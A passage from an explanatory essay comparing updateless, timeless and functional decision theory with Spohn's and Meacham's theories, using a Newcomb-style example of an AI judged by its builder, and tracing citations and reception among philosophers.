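The answer isn't tied to a time, so it doesn't matter when a predictor worked it out. If someone predicted the agent's choice before she was born by running the right computation, the prediction still depended on that computation's output. Spohn cannot draw an arrow from her decision to that prediction, because his causes precede their effects. Since the answer isn't tied to a time, Yudkowsky's agent can also start thinking about Newcomb's problem when she is already in front of the boxes and take only one, even if she had not committed to doing so beforehand.

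Yudkowsky calls early commitment "an expensive retreat to second-best". He claims that a causal agent who could rewrite its own program would turn itself into a crippled version of a timeless agent, presumably because the rewriting could influence only predictions made afterwards. Spohn's agent is limited in the same way. A two-boxer could reply that Spohn's theory at least relies on ordinary causes, while Yudkowsky has to explain why an agent may treat the result of a calculation as something she controls.

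The similarity with Spohn doesn't extend to updatelessness, because timeless agents update on what they observe. One participant in an online discussion of these theories suggested that combining Spohn's causal theory with Meacham's initial credences would give roughly a causal form of updateless or functional decision theory.

### What the shared computation changes

Another participant in that discussion concluded that cohesive decision theory was basically the original updateless theory. Dai replied that Meacham's rule lacks the idea about computation. He considered it closer to an updateless form of evidential or causal decision theory, depending on the version of the rule. He also pointed out that his own theory was originally evidential, not causal.

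Updateless decision theory and Meacham's evidential version give the same results in the table because in all four cases the predictor runs the agent's computation. They differ if he predicts by other means. Suppose an AI faces Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at which company built the AI. He puts the million in the box if the builder was Acme and leaves the box empty if it was a rival, because 99 percent of Acme's earlier machines took one box and 99 percent of the rival's took both. None of those machines ran this AI's program. The two companies have built the same number of machines, and the AI doesn't know which of them built it.

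If the AI's initial credences match these figures, a plan to take one box is strong evidence that Acme built it. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, that plan is worth 990,000 and the plan to take both boxes is worth 11,000, so the AI takes one box. In Dai's original formula, the AI considers one program for a world in which Acme built it and another for a world in which the rival did. The AI's output affects what it takes in each world, but not who built it. Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more in each world, so the AI takes both.

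In this case updateless decision theory agrees with the causal version of Meacham's rule. When the predictor runs the AI's program, even if he ran it long ago, updateless decision theory agrees with the evidential version. The idea about computation therefore gives a test of which correlations matter that differs from both the causal and the evidential tests.

This way of drawing the line is easiest to apply to an AI that knows its own program. Humans don't know theirs, and predictors of humans usually rely on something less exact than a copy. Dai has said he does not know how to apply the algorithmic approach to humans, and that this makes him somewhat suspicious that it may be wrong. Meacham's agent can compare her plans without a view about which program she runs.

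Even an AI that knows its own program would have trouble using the evidential formula to compare plans. Meacham assumes that credences are ordinary probabilities over possibilities, and ordinary probabilities give every truth of arithmetic a value of 1. An AI with such credences that knew its program and every input would therefore be certain what it was going to do. It would have a credence of 0 in following any other plan, so evaluating that plan with the formula would require dividing by 0.

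Yudkowsky's agent avoids this by being uncertain about the results of computations that she could in principle work out. She considers what he calls "(impossible) possible worlds", in which a known program returns a different answer from its actual one. He admits that he doesn't fully know how to draw the graphs for such cases. One gap he lists concerns computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly, which is probably how a realistic predictor would work.

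The shared computation also settles ties between equally good plans in Dai's game, where Meacham's wording would let the two copies follow different plans.

### Who has cited whom

Neither Meacham's article nor Spohn's cites anything from LessWrong. A later article on functional decision theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares in the *Journal of Philosophy*, cites both. These citations show that people working on functional decision theory knew of the two philosophers, but they don't show that the earlier forum posts drew on them. Dai thinks he had come across Meacham's and Spohn's articles and then forgotten them, since he had not worked actively on decision theory for years.

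Work on functional decision theory doesn't always feature Dai prominently either. Someone involved in it recalled that one reason they had not called the theory updateless or cited Dai much was that he disagreed with its use of causal graphs.

Philosophers have discussed Arntzenius's proposal more than Meacham's. Joyce, Plommer, Ahmed and Weatherson each respond to part of the debate about regret, deliberation or the baseball bets. Greene and Barnett discuss rules like Meacham's, but one participant in the online discussion thought cohesive decision theory had received little attention. This may be partly because Meacham presented it briefly.

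The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists five works related to Spohn's article, including *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* and *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. It omits Poellinger's reply and the article by Viger and colleagues. The list is evidence that others have read Spohn, but it gives little indication of how many accept his argument.

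The philosopher Hilary Greaves said in an interview that proponents of the forum theories had not written them up as precisely as causal and evidential decision theory, so she couldn't tell whether they were genuine competitors. Dai largely accepts this complaint about his own theory. He says he and others have not found a rigorous formulation without serious open problems, and he admits he dislikes writing academic papers.

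Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says he recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of revisions. Schwarz published the reasons for his recommendation to explain why the theory has had trouble gaining ground among philosophers. He also thinks the theory is wrong, but treats that as a separate point.
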